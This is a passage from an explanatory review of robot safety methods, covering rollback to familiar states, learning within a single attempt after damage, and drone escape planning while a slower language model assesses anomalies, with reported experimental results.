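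The researchers ran 384 simulated attempts per version. The table gives the results for π0, a model related to those in Landeg and Tambe's tests. Lou and colleagues combined SAFE, an earlier failure detector, with two simple responses.

| Version | Task success | Attempts with a body hazard | Attempts with an object hazard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| π0 alone | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| New action from the current position | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
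| SAFE, then stop | 56.3% | 4.7% | 10.7% |
| SAFE, then backtrack | 58.0% | 4.4% | 9.9% |
| SafeLoop | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Drawing a new action without moving the arm back more than halved the object hazards, so some of the rollback's benefit came from trying again. Moving the arm back mattered more for body hazards, because an arm wedged against something may stay stuck whatever action the model proposes next. The rollback removed many dangerous events but hardly changed how often the model succeeded at its task.

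Lou and colleagues ran three tasks 25 times each on real robots and report about 78 per cent fewer hazards on average, with roughly the same success rate. They first retrained the hazard predictor on labelled images from the real setting. The robot decides only about once a second, so an object that starts to slip just after a decision could hit the floor before the next one.

Zhang and colleagues' system, Counterfactual Realignment or CoRe, goes further and works out a new place from which to rejoin the task:

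1. It searches the recorded attempt for a recovery anchor, the latest familiar moment from which the robot could continue without losing completed work.
2. It simulates how the frozen model would continue from there. The program builds artificial camera images from stored colour and depth measurements, gives them to the model, calculates where the proposed action would take the arm, and repeats the cycle.
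3. It stops the simulation just before the arm would touch anything. This position becomes the rejoin state.
4. It works out which displaced objects need to go back to their places. Objects that the instruction names, or that lie close to the task, always go back. For the others, it tests small sets first and accepts the first set with which the simulated arm follows nearly the same path as if every object had gone back.
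5. Only now does the robot move. It returns the selected objects, brings the arm to the rejoin state and lets the model continue.

The researchers tested CoRe on a real robot arm with 20 attempts per disturbance. Before the disturbances, the same model succeeded in 58 of 60 ordinary attempts.

| Disturbance during the task | π0.5 alone | With CoRe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instruction changes to a different object | 6/20 | 18/20 |
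| Instruction changes to a different skill | 1/20 | 18/20 |
| New instruction conflicts with work already done | 1/20 | 18/20 |
| Arm knocked off course | 9/20 | 17/20 |
| All objects moved | 4/20 | 19/20 |

Collisions and emergency stops fell from 21 to 5 in these 100 attempts. This is strong evidence that a frozen model can recover from disturbances missing from its training, although three of the five disturbances were changes of instruction rather than physical emergencies.

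The simulation step may contribute less than these figures suggest. In a separate test with 270 simulated attempts per version, CoRe succeeded in 90.7 per cent of attempts. A version that only returned the arm and all objects to the recovery anchor succeeded in 89.6 per cent, or three fewer attempts. CoRe's main advantage over this plain rollback was that it moved fewer objects and finished the task sooner after the recovery.

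CoRe is also too slow for a car or a falling robot. Planning a recovery typically took 9.7 seconds, and the movement took another 8.8. Picking up and replacing a single object took about 47 seconds in total.

Other recent systems reuse different parts of familiar experience. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) applies to models that predict both their actions and an image of the desired future. After a deviation, it replaces the predicted image with a stored familiar one, and the model generates only the actions to reach it. *Retrieve to Act* (2026) corrects the arm's path with short movements from the training data. It selects them by geometry rather than appearance, because a change in viewpoint or lighting can corrupt what the model extracts from the images. *ForkCast* (2026) addresses the choice between repairs. A different camera view may help if something hides the target, but the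 arm needs a new path if the target has moved.

### Does familiar mean safe?

All of these methods rely to some degree on the assumption that familiar states are safe. This is reasonable because demonstrations mostly show successful work, so the states in them were safe when they were recorded. The trained policy also performs best in those states. But a particular state may have become unsafe since the recording.

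The assumption holds for a drone in ground effect. Close to the ground, the surface obstructs the air the rotors push down, which increases thrust. For a single rotor of radius R at height h, a standard approximation multiplies the thrust by 1 / (1 − (R/4h)²). With a radius of 15 centimetres, the increase is about 16 per cent at a height of 10 centimetres and less than 1 per cent at 50. Suppose engineers trained the drone's controller only at heights above a metre, and a gust pushes the drone down to 10 centimetres. The drone can return to conditions in which the controller works by climbing, because the disturbance depends only on height, the drone has just come down through the air above it, and a simple command to climb does not need an accurate controller.

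#### The way back is blocked

If a robot meets something unfamiliar in a corridor and backs out by replaying its stored path, it would hit a person who had stepped behind it since it drove in. The cameras in Wang and colleagues' experiments covered 140 degrees, so if they all faced forwards, the policy received no images of the path behind the robot. Reichlin and colleagues' gradient has a similar weakness, since it points towards the demonstrated positions even when an obstacle is in the way.

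Lou and colleagues' method checks the new path for collisions and cancels the rollback if it finds no clear one. This prevents a harmful retreat but leaves the robot with the policy that caused the alarm, so the design needs another fallback, such as a verified stop. An agent that can turn to one side, like Wang and colleagues' robot, has another option. A car at speed must stop before it can reverse, so the closest familiar state it can reach may be a slower speed in the same lane.

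#### The world has changed for good

If a robot arm knocks a glass off a table and breaks it, the arm can return to its earlier position, but the glass stays broken. The model may then reach for a glass that is no longer there, or sweep through the pieces. Landeg and Tambe acknowledge that their method can't recover from a failure that has made the task impossible, and Lou and colleagues count irreversible changes as hazards or failures. CoRe can also put displaced objects back. If a grasp fails or an object is out of reach, it reports what went wrong and requests human intervention.

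Damage to the robot itself is harder to handle. If a motor loses half its power, the arm can return to a familiar position and still move differently from there. Reichlin and colleagues' recovery action would also become unreliable, because it depends on actions moving the gripper as far as they did in training.

#### The familiar state has become dangerous

Suppose a robot has been told to stir what is in a pan, and a cook slides the pan off a burner that has caught fire. CoRe always restores displaced objects that the instruction names, and the familiar arrangement has the pan on the burner, so CoRe might put the pan back in the fire. Its simulated images might not prevent this, because it makes the main view by editing a picture from the recovery anchor, which may date from before the fire.

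Lou and colleagues come closest to a reply, because they choose stored positions by predicted hazard instead of familiarity. But their predictor, like Recovery RL, needs examples of each new type of hazard, and they say that a safe waypoint is "not a formal certificate". The stored risk estimate dates from when the robot saved the position, and a person may have put a hand there since. A collision check on the new path protects the hand only if the planner's model of the scene includes it. The robot could repeat the hazard forecast with current images on the way back and stop if the risk rose. Landeg and Tambe's adaptive version similarly re-estimates the probability of failure during the retreat, but it estimates whether the task will fail, not whether someone will get hurt, and uses the result to decide when to try again.

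#### The same failure can happen again

A familiar state may be safe to occupy and still lead back to failure, since the failed attempt usually passed through it too. Landeg and Tambe suggest that a second attempt may differ because the arm returns only approximately, the scene has changed or the model samples other actions. Their experiments do not show which of these differences matters most, and none of them helps much if an unfamiliar obstacle still blocks the only route the policy has learned. Lou and colleagues limit the number of rollbacks for this reason, and QWALE, a method for learning within a single attempt, gives more weight to earlier states that were valuable for the task.

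## Learning a new behaviour within a single attempt

A walking robot with a broken leg can fall over using its normal gait even after it gets back to a flat floor. It has to find a different way of moving during the same outing in which the leg broke.

### One attempt without resets

*You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) calls this setting single-life reinforcement learning. Its example is a robot that has to fetch an object from a collapsed building. It may know the building from before the collapse, but nobody can reach the robot if it gets stuck behind debris.

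The agent starts with recorded experience from one environment and then gets a single long attempt in another to earn as much discounted reward as possible. The task, the available actions and the way the agent describes its state stay the same, but the world may respond differently to actions, or the attempt may begin somewhere different. Nobody intervenes or returns the agent to its starting point, and it may receive no reward until it finishes.

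Ordinary reinforcement learning relies heavily on resets, which let a robot that gets stuck in practice start again. In a simulated reaching task, *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) found that a robot without resets explored poorly and learned much more slowly or not at all. In further tests, the robot recovered this loss by acting more randomly whenever its performance stalled.

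Value estimates from earlier training can also be badly wrong in unfamiliar states. An agent that overestimates the value of such a state may stay near it for the rest of the attempt.

Chen and colleagues also assume that the agent can recover from any mistake on its own, which excludes cases such as a robot falling off a roof or a car hitting a pedestrian. Their setting is therefore a good model of an agent that is stuck but not of one about to crash.

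### QWALE: a reward for reaching useful familiar states

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, Q-weighted adversarial learning (QWALE), gives the agent an extra reward for reaching states that resemble its earlier experience. This guides it back from unfamiliar states, as the density-based recovery of Reichlin and colleagues does. But QWALE also favours the states from which the agent expects to do well at the task, and it keeps changing the trained policy during the attempt:

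1. Before the attempt, the agent practises in the original environment. Engineers keep 50,000 recorded steps and a frozen copy of its value function, Q(s, a). Here Q estimates future reward, whereas in Recovery RL it estimated risk.
2. During the attempt, the agent takes an action and adds the result to a second record.
3. A small network called the discriminator learns to tell the two records apart. Its output q(s) is the estimated probability that state s comes from the earlier one. Training minimises L = −E_old[exp(Q(s, a) − b) ln q(s)] − E_new[ln(1 − q(s))]. The program rescales Q to between 0 and 1, and b is the value at the agent's most recent step.
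4. The agent's reward becomes r′ = r − ln(1 − q(s)), where r is the ordinary task reward.
5. Soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, uses both records and the new reward to update the policy. The cycle then repeats.

If the discriminator has learned as much as it can, the extra reward for a state is ln(1 + wp/n), where p is the state's share of the old record, n is its share of the new one, and w = exp(Q − b). The extra reward is zero for a state that never occurred in the old record. If a state is equally common in both records and b is 0.5, the extra reward is 0.97 when Q is 1 and 0.47 when Q is 0. If the agent stays in the state with Q = 1 until that state is ten times as common in the new record as in the old one, the extra reward falls to 0.15, which encourages the agent to move on.

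### How well QWALE works

Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on four simulated tasks:

- A gripper has to bring a mug to a target, but the mug starts in a new place.
- A point has to travel 100 units in a wind that was absent from practice. At every step, the wind pushes it 0.8 to 0.9 units sideways and 0.2 units back, while the point can move at most 1 unit in each direction.
- A two-legged runner has to clear ten hurdles after practising on an empty track.
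- A robot arm has to close a microwave and a cabinet, having practised closing only one at a time.

Each method had ten attempts per task, with a limit of 200,000 steps. The table shows the number of successes.

| Method | Mug | Wind | Hurdles | Kitchen | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained policy, no further learning | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5/40 |
| Learning from scratch | 8 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 19/40 |
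| Further training of the trained policy | 7 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 19/40 |
| The same, with a bonus for exploring | 7 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 15/40 |
| Discriminator without value weights | 8 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 26/40 |
| QWALE | 9 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 35/40 |

Learning during the attempt mattered, since the unchanged policy nearly always failed. But earlier training could also hinder the agent. In the wind, an agent that learned from scratch succeeded eight times, while one that continued from its trained policy succeeded once.

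QWALE also needed 20 to 40 per cent fewer steps on average than the next best method. Ten attempts are too few to settle the comparison on any one task. For example, QWALE averaged 44,400 steps with the mug (standard error 24,600), against 61,500 for the runner-up (standard error 28,700). QWALE's lowest average on all four tasks is more convincing evidence.

The main obstacle to using QWALE in an emergency is time. Its median attempt took from 1,700 steps in the wind to 68,900 over the hurdles. At 20 steps per second, a typical rate for a walking robot, that is 85 seconds to 57 minutes (calculated). The program collects 1,000 steps before it starts updating its networks, which would take 50 seconds at that rate. An agent that already understood the wind could have reached the goal in about 120 steps.

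### ROAM: choosing among behaviours the agent already has

*Adapt On-the-Go* (Chen, Chada and colleagues, 2023) presents Robust Autonomous Modulation (ROAM), a method that shortens the process. The agent first learns several behaviours, such as normal walking and a separate limp for each locked knee. During the attempt, it selects one at every time step.

Each behaviour i has its own value function, Vᵢ(s), which estimates the future reward if the robot uses that behaviour from state s. The robot could simply choose the highest value, but the estimates are often too high in states that a behaviour never visited in training. Before deployment, engineers therefore retrain the value functions to minimise

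(1 − β) × (ordinary prediction error) + β × (−ln[exp Vⱼ(s) / Σₖ exp Vₖ(s)]).

Here s is a state that the robot recorded while using behaviour j. The second term raises the value of j in that state and lowers the value of every other behaviour. In one simulated test, the average value of behaviours in states recorded while using other behaviours fell from 746 to 543, while the average value in states recorded while using the same behaviour stayed at 779.

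During the attempt, the robot chooses behaviour i with probability exp Vᵢ(s) / Σₖ exp Vₖ(s). If two behaviours have values of 12 and 10, it chooses the first 88 per cent of the time. It carries out one action from the chosen behaviour and then chooses again. It can also keep training the behaviours it uses.

Chen and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if β is large enough, a behaviour for which the state is unfamiliar cannot have a higher value than one for which it is familiar. This helps when at least one behaviour has led to similar states before. In a completely unforeseen situation there may be none, and the robot again relies on guesses.

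The first tests of ROAM used a simulated Go1, a four-legged robot from Unitree. In one test, a different joint froze every 5 seconds, and none of the robot's nine behaviours had been practised with that joint frozen. In the other, every 2.5 seconds one or two feet became more slippery than they had been in training for any of the robot's four behaviours. The table gives the average time to finish the course, converted from time steps at 20 per second.

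| Method | Frozen joints | Slippery feet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Further training of one policy | 190 s | 404 s |
| ROAM, selection only | 78 s | 63 s |
| ROAM, selection and further training | 60 s | 51 s |

Selection accounts for most of the gain. These times cover the whole walk, but conditions changed every few seconds, so the robot must have adjusted much faster than that. The weight β needs to be chosen carefully, because on slippery feet the robot took 772 steps with β at 0.5 and 7,610 with β at 0.01.

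Chen and colleagues then gave a real Go1 five behaviours and set it tasks it had never practised. They compared their method with a classifier that chose the behaviour whose training states most resembled the robot's current state. Each figure is an average of three trials, and "falls" includes readjustments.

| Task | Normal walking | Classifier | ROAM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pulling a 6.2 kg load | 45.3 s, 2.3 falls | 42.7 s, 3.0 falls | 25.7 s, 0.7 falls |
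| Pulling a load that changes weight | 32.0 s, 1.0 falls | 28.3 s, 1.3 falls | 24.3 s, 0.3 falls |
| Roller skates on the front feet | did not finish | 62.3 s, 2.7 falls | 27.3 s, 1.0 falls |

With the heavy load, the robot often selected a limp it had learned with a frozen joint on the loaded leg, so the other three legs did the pulling. This is good evidence that an old behaviour can solve a new problem. But there were only three trials, and on roller skates the robot still averaged one fall or readjustment per trial.

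When ROAM only selects behaviours, it also doesn't learn from bad choices. If an action leaves the robot in the same state, the values don't change, so the robot is just as likely to make the same choice again.

### Intelligent Trial and Error: a map of gaits

ROAM had at most 13 behaviours to choose from, while the six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) had about 13,000. The paper's method, Intelligent Trial and Error, builds this collection in simulation before deployment and searches it after the robot is damaged.

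A gait has 36 settings with 21 possible values each, which allows about 4 × 10⁴⁷ combinations. The designers therefore sort gaits by a simpler description, the share of time that each of the six legs touches the ground. With five levels per leg, this gives a grid of 5⁶, or 15,625, cells. An algorithm called MAP-Elites fills the grid as follows:

1. It generates 400 random gaits, simulates each for 5 seconds on an undamaged robot, and measures how far the robot walks.
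2. It stores each gait in the cell that matches its leg contacts, but keeps only the fastest gait per cell.
3. It picks a stored gait at random, changes some of its settings, simulates the result and stores it if the cell is empty or the new gait is faster.
4. It repeats step 3 until it has tried 40 million gaits.

This took two weeks on a 16-core computer, but engineers have to do it only once for each robot design.

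The robot starts its search when its walking speed drops by a set amount. It doesn't have to work out what has broken. The search is a form of Bayesian optimisation, as in Maguire and colleagues' car, but it starts from the simulated speeds instead of treating all options as equal. The predicted speed of gait x is

μ(x) = M(x) + k K⁻¹ (y − m).

M(x) is the gait's simulated speed, y contains the speeds measured in trials so far, and m contains the simulated speeds of the same gaits. As in the car's search, k and K contain covariances, here based on how similar the gaits' leg contacts are. Suppose a gait with a simulated speed of 0.30 metres per second reaches only 0.05 on the damaged robot. The predicted speed of a related gait, with a simulated speed of 0.28 and a correlation of 0.5, then drops to about 0.155. One failed trial can therefore rule out a whole group of gaits that depend on the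 broken leg. The search ends when a tested gait reaches 90 per cent of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

Cully and colleagues ran 40 experiments on the real robot in each of six conditions. The table gives median speeds in metres per second. The baseline is a standard hand-designed gait that always keeps three legs on the ground.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | After the search |
|---|---:|---:|
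| No damage | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

After the four kinds of damage, the median search took 8 trials and 66 seconds. The middle 90 per cent of searches took 24 to 134 seconds, so some exceeded the paper's headline figure of "less than two minutes". The damaged robot kept 53 to 75 per cent (calculated) of the speed it reached with the same method when intact. This is a fairer measure than the comparison with a gait designed for six working legs.

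The researchers also damaged an eight-jointed arm in 14 ways and had it reach for a bin, 15 times for each kind of damage. It succeeded every time with 12 kinds of damage, usually in less than half a minute. With the other two, it succeeded 60 and 80 per cent of the time, because the robot can only choose behaviours that the simulation stored in the map, and the positions that would have worked were not there.

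The experiments do not fully meet the conditions of single-life learning. Each trial was a separate 5-second walk. Gaits that turned the robot over scored zero, and someone presumably then had to set it upright. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a successor, Reset-free Trial and Error, which uses the same kind of map without returning the robot to its starting point.

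### Newer results

*Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest recent demonstration of learning in one attempt. The robot had to balance a sliding puck on a platform supported by six flexible, motor-driven struts. It started with no recorded data and no simulation, learned a model of how the platform and puck move, and used the model to plan its actions.

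Halfway through each session of about 16 minutes, the researchers either buckled three of the robot's six struts or cut through them with bolt cutters. The robot kept learning, without a reset, for the remaining 8 minutes or so. In five sessions for each kind of damage, it ended up balancing the puck about as well as an intact robot.

However, the set-up was forgiving because walls stopped the puck from falling off the platform and ending the attempt. Even so, in a harder version with targets all over the platform, the puck often got stuck in a corner, where the robot learned almost nothing. Avtges and colleagues solved this by starting with targets near the centre and gradually moving them outwards, but an agent in an emergency cannot arrange to face the easiest part first.

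Other researchers are trying to adapt vision-language-action models during use. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, update such a model during the task, using estimated progress as the reward. Ji, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *VANE*, warn that each update changes the robot's next actions before anyone knows whether it was an improvement. Their more cautious updates raised a simulated arm's success rate by 3.2 percentage points over ordinary updating. *VLRLA* (2026) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and gives it a record of earlier actions and rewards, but it draws on several attempts.

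In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025), a robot builds a collection of gaits by practising in the real world, which avoids simulator errors. The collection helped it cope with damage, although another method did better when whole legs failed. *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) tests a harder case, in which a soft robot with an unfamiliar body and a new actuator failure gets nine trials and no stored gaits. If the search finds nothing better, the robot can keep using its normal gait despite the failure.

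### Which emergencies leave enough time

The methods differ enormously in speed, mainly because they do different amounts of the work beforehand.

| Method | Time needed | Available beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAM | 0.05 s per choice | 4 to 13 behaviours with value estimates | A changing mix of old behaviours, with optional retraining |
| Intelligent Trial and Error | 66 s, or 8 trials | About 13,000 simulated gaits | One stored gait and a corrected map |
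| Avtges and colleagues' soft robot | About 8 min after the damage | Up to 8 min of practice in the same session | A new way of balancing |
| QWALE | 85 s to 57 min at 20 steps per second | 50,000 recorded steps, a policy and value estimates | A changed policy |

The two fastest methods respond online, but they mostly choose among existing actions. Like prepared fallbacks, they have the weakness that someone must build a suitable collection in advance. QWALE and the soft robot can produce behaviour that nobody stored, but they take minutes to do so.

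Maguire and colleagues' car had about 1.4 seconds between the alarm and a collision. In that time, Intelligent Trial and Error would not finish its first trial, while ROAM could make 28 choices. ROAM might work if the car's behaviours included full braking and a swerve to each side. But its value estimates would have to rank those behaviours correctly for an object that was absent from all their training, and ROAM's published tests involve only walking robots. A drone that loses its lift 20 metres up hits the ground in about 2 seconds, so it too could choose a behaviour but would not have time to experiment.

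A legged robot that breaks a leg on level ground can usually take a minute to adapt. For a robot trapped in a collapsed building, even QWALE's 57 minutes may be acceptable if its battery lasts. Stopping can also give a robot more time. A warehouse robot with a damaged wheel can brake and then try new ways of driving, provided it isn't blocking an exit.

Even with plenty of time, the trials can cause harm. A six-legged robot that tests a gait for 5 seconds at 0.3 metres per second covers 1.5 metres, enough to take it over the edge of a staircase. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) points to versions of Bayesian optimisation that search for improvement within safety constraints. Their safety depends on a model that predicts the result of each action, and a model based on the intact robot may be wrong about the movements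 that the damage has changed. The robot could reduce this risk by starting with short, slow trials and using the first gait that works at all to move away from the stairs.

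## Keeping several escapes open while a slower model decides

A language model can assess a strange scene without physical trials because it has general knowledge, about burning roofs for example, that the robot's own training lacked. But it needs time. In the AESOP tests by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-4 took almost 19 seconds per answer. A drone flying at 2.5 metres per second could cover 47 metres in that time and pass the last field where it could have landed.

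AESOP's planner lets the drone keep moving while it waits for the slower model's answer, as long as its escape routes stay within reach. Stopping to wait would be simplest, but fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover as quadrotors can, and stopping at every alarm wastes time because many are false.

### Model predictive control and recovery sets

In model predictive control, the controller uses a model of the machine at every time step to find the sequence of actions that minimizes an objective function over a short horizon of T steps, subject to limits such as maximum thrust. It carries out only the first action, measures the machine's new state and plans again.

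A plan that keeps a drone safe for four seconds may still end with the drone about to hit a wall. Engineers can prevent this by requiring the plan to end in a recovery set R, a set of safe states that the machine can stay within. Formally, if f(x, u) is the state that follows when the machine takes action u in state x, then every x in R must have an allowed action u for which f(x, u) is also in R. For example, a drone that has landed in a field can stay there by keeping its motors off.

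*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) uses recovery sets to protect robots whose vision fails. At every step, the controller plans a normal path that uses vision and a fallback path that reaches a recovery set using only the remaining sensors. Both paths must begin with the same action, so if an alarm goes off at the next step, the robot can still follow the fallback path it has already planned.

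In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. It kept a landing site on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed once it had found a path to a site on the far side. A drone whose planner looked for a fallback only after its vision had failed crash-landed on the road.

The fallback also depends on an alarm that rarely misses a failure. The researchers recorded runs in which they knew the true error of the vision system, and noted the novelty score when that error first exceeded a set limit. The monitor compares each new score with the n scores recorded at such failures. Its chance of missing a failure is at most

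δ + 1/(n + 1) + D,

where δ is a risk that the designers choose, and D, between 0 and 1, measures how much the failures in use differ from the recorded ones.

The researchers calibrated the monitor on 100 simulated runs of an aircraft taxiing in changing weather and tested it on 900 more. With the total risk limited to 10 per cent, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80 per cent of the runs that the fallback cut short would otherwise have ended in failure. But the calibration runs had the same mix of weather as the tests, so D was zero. For a kind of failure that nobody has recorded, D could be close to 1, and the bound would then provide no guarantee.

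### How AESOP plans its escapes

The 2023 controller cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, and it does not account for a slow decision. AESOP's planner addresses both problems. Engineers give it several recovery sets, R₁ to R_d, such as a field, a car park and a rooftop, and an upper limit of K time steps on the language model's response time.

At every step, the planner computes a normal path (i = 0) and an escape path to each recovery set it has selected (i = 1, 2 and so on). It minimises the cost of the normal path alone, subject to these constraints:

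- Every path starts from the drone's current state and follows its dynamics, xᵢ(k + 1) = f(xᵢ(k), uᵢ(k)).
- Every state and action stays within its limits, such as a safe distance from obstacles.
- Each escape path ends in its own recovery set, so xᵢ(T + 1) lies in Rᵢ.
- The normal path and all the escape paths begin with the same action, u₀(0) = uᵢ(0).
- The escape paths share all their actions for the first K steps, and only then separate.

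The shared first action keeps the escapes possible during normal flight, as in the 2023 controller. The escapes also share their first K steps because the language model has not yet chosen one when the alarm is raised. The drone can fly these steps while the model decides, and the escapes separate only when the answer is due.

When AESOP's fast detector, which compares the scene with stored normal experience, raises an alarm, the system works as follows:

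1. The planner fixes the list of escapes that are currently possible and sends it to the language model with a description of the scene.
2. While the drone waits, the planner computes new paths at every step. Both the planning horizon and the shared part get one step shorter each time, so the drone cannot keep postponing its escape.
3. If the model classifies the anomaly as harmless, the drone resumes its normal flight. If the model chooses an escape, the planner drops the others and steers the drone to that recovery set.

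Suppose a drone is flying at 3 metres per second and can slow down by at most 1.5 metres per second every second, so it needs 3 metres to stop. If the far edge of the only safe field is 6 metres ahead, the drone can continue at full speed for one second before it must brake to stop within the field. A model that takes 1.5 seconds would answer too late. But if the drone starts slowing by just 0.4 metres per second every second when the alarm is raised, it can still stop within the field when the answer arrives. If the anomaly turns out to be harmless, the drone has lost less than half a metre of progress.

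The planner must also choose which recovery sets to keep within reach. In the simulations, it solved the planning problem for several combinations of at least two sets and used the workable solution with the best objective value. The whole process ran about 42 times per second on a Jetson AGX Orin's processor.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 in the AESOP paper makes three promises:

- The drone always stays within the limits on its states and actions.
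- At least one recovery set is always within reach.
- If the language model chooses a recovery set after an alarm, the drone reaches that set within T + 1 steps of the alarm and stays there.

These promises depend on the following assumptions:

- The model f predicts the drone's movement exactly, and the drone knows its own state.
- The drone can remain in each recovery set indefinitely without breaking a limit.
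- The planner can find a solution at the start of the flight.
- The language model answers within K steps and chooses from the escapes it was offered.

The planner must also finish each calculation within one time step.

The theorem holds because any escape path that works now provides a valid path at the next step. After the drone carries out the first action, the rest of the path still leads to the recovery set, and one more action can keep the drone there. The same argument works during the wait, because the remaining parts of all the offered paths stay valid until they separate.

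However, the theorem guarantees only one escape during normal flight. After one step, the old escape paths share only K − 1 further actions, and the planner may find no new set of paths that share K. A single path doesn't need to share actions with any other, so it always remains available. Sinha and colleagues report that several escapes stayed possible in practice.

The theorem also doesn't establish whether an escape is a good idea. A burning rooftop satisfies the definition of a recovery set if the limits cover only position, speed and thrust. The system relies on the detector to identify the fire and on the language model to reject the rooftop.

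### Does the language model choose well?

Sinha and colleagues tested whether several language models could decide if an aircraft should continue or divert in unusual scenes from their air-taxi scenarios. For example, a plane on a known flight path was harmless, while a fighter jet was a reason to divert.

| Model | Dangerous scenes: diverted | Harmless scenes: diverted | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
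| Llama 2 (7B) | 52% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 54% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step | 82% | 28% | 77% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 6% | 79% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 89% | 10% | 90% |

These models are now out of date, but the results show the conflict between speed and accuracy. GPT-4 reached 90 per cent accuracy only with step-by-step reasoning, which took almost 19 seconds. GPT-3.5 answered in 3.1 seconds but was right only 77 per cent of the time. Even the best model missed 11 per cent of the dangerous scenes. The test also covered only whether to divert, which is easier than choosing where to go.

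### Results in simulation and on a real drone

Sinha and colleagues then ran 500 simulations in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment between 1 and 4 seconds into the flight. The drone could move at up to 1.5 metres per second in each direction and had four recovery areas: two fields, a rooftop and a car park. The planner planned 4 seconds ahead and allowed 1.5 seconds for the language model's answer.

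AESOP reached the area the language model chose in 100 per cent of runs. A version of the 2023 controller that ignored the model's latency succeeded in 23 per cent, and a planner that began looking for an escape only after the model's answer arrived succeeded in 15 per cent.

The 100 per cent follows from the theorem, since the simulation satisfied its assumptions. The other two planners' poor results are more informative. Both kept flying normally until the answer came, by which time the chosen area was often out of reach. But neither braked to a hover at the alarm and waited, which is the most obvious alternative. At these low speeds, a hovering quadrotor might well have kept most of the areas within reach. The simulation therefore shows that planners must allow for latency, but not that a quadrotor needs a tree of escape paths to do so.

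The researchers also flew a real quadrotor that had to land on a red box. It could escape by landing on a blue box or hovering in a holding zone. When another drone was on the red box, the quadrotor diverted to the blue one. When drones occupied both boxes, it went to the holding zone. In both cases it pulled back from the red box while the slower model chose where it would go.

These flights show that the system can work, but the paper gives no success rate over repeated trials. The drone flew at no more than 1 metre per second, and an external motion-capture system measured its position. It jumped slightly before landing on the blue box. The researchers attribute this to a gap in the motion-capture coverage and to ground effect, which the planner's model left out. The theorem assumes an exact model, so it did not strictly apply to this landing.

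### When the answer comes late

The simulation's 1.5-second limit matched another group's measurements of GPT-4's response time to short conversational prompts, but even GPT-3.5 took more than twice as long on average when reasoning step by step. An average GPT-3.5 answer would leave less than a second of the simulation's 4-second horizon to finish the escape. GPT-4's step-by-step answer would typically arrive long after the drone should have landed.

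For the real drone, the researchers timed 500 GPT-3.5 queries and set K to 4.3 seconds, which was long enough for 95 per cent of them. No answer exceeded the limit during the flights. But if 1 answer in 20 is late, at least one late answer is more likely than not after 14 alarms (calculated, assuming independent delays). A lost network connection could prevent any answer from arriving.

If the model answers too late, the drone reaches the end of the stretch that the escape paths share. It then has to take one escape before the model has chosen, which may put the others out of reach. The theorem no longer guarantees that the drone can reach the area the model chooses. Designers could set a default escape, and the drone would still reach a recovery set within its physical limits, but that set might be the burning rooftop. Sinha and colleagues leave the choice of a fallback after a timeout to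 future work.

Newer models can still be slow to respond. Baumann, Boyle and colleagues timed 475 queries from a navigation system to Gemini 3.1 Pro in *LocalNav* (2026). Responses took 10.9 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5.7 seconds. If the times followed a normal distribution, a time limit of about 20 seconds would cover 95 per cent of them.

Smaller models can be faster. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), Gemma 3 27B took 4.1 seconds on a data-centre graphics card and correctly predicted 91 per cent of safe conditions and 85 per cent of unsafe ones. Without step-by-step reasoning, it took 2.8 seconds, but these rates fell to 61 and 77 per cent. Qwen3-VL 30B, which reasons at length before answering, took 26.6 seconds. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) puts π0's time to produce robot movements at 53 milliseconds on a Jetson Thor,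 but π0 does not write out any reasoning about what a scene means.

### Letting the clock decide

Iqbal (2026), in *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning*, removes the need for a limit on the model's response time. The robot calculates the latest moment at which it can start braking and still stop safely, and it brakes then whether or not the model has answered:

1. The program considers braking after 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 10 seconds.
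2. For each time, it predicts the robot's path and widens it to allow for errors in the robot's movement. It also draws a disc around each pedestrian's predicted position, which grows with time.
3. The deadline is the latest braking time for which the widened path stays clear of walls and pedestrians while the robot is moving. If there is none, the robot brakes at once.
4. If an answer arrives, the robot adopts the new route only after it has passed the same check.

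Iqbal sets the margins from simulated examples, so they hold with a chosen probability only in conditions like those examples.

In 81,000 simulated missions, a robot moved through corridors while a small language model, Qwen3-4B, interpreted signs or delivery requests. Full reasoning reduced wrong decisions from 25 to 1 per cent for signs and from 37 to 2 per cent for deliveries. In tests on a desktop computer with reasoning limited to 256 tokens (short pieces of text), the robot had 64 per cent fewer late arrivals for signs when it kept moving until the deadline than when it stopped to wait. It never collided with anything while it was moving.

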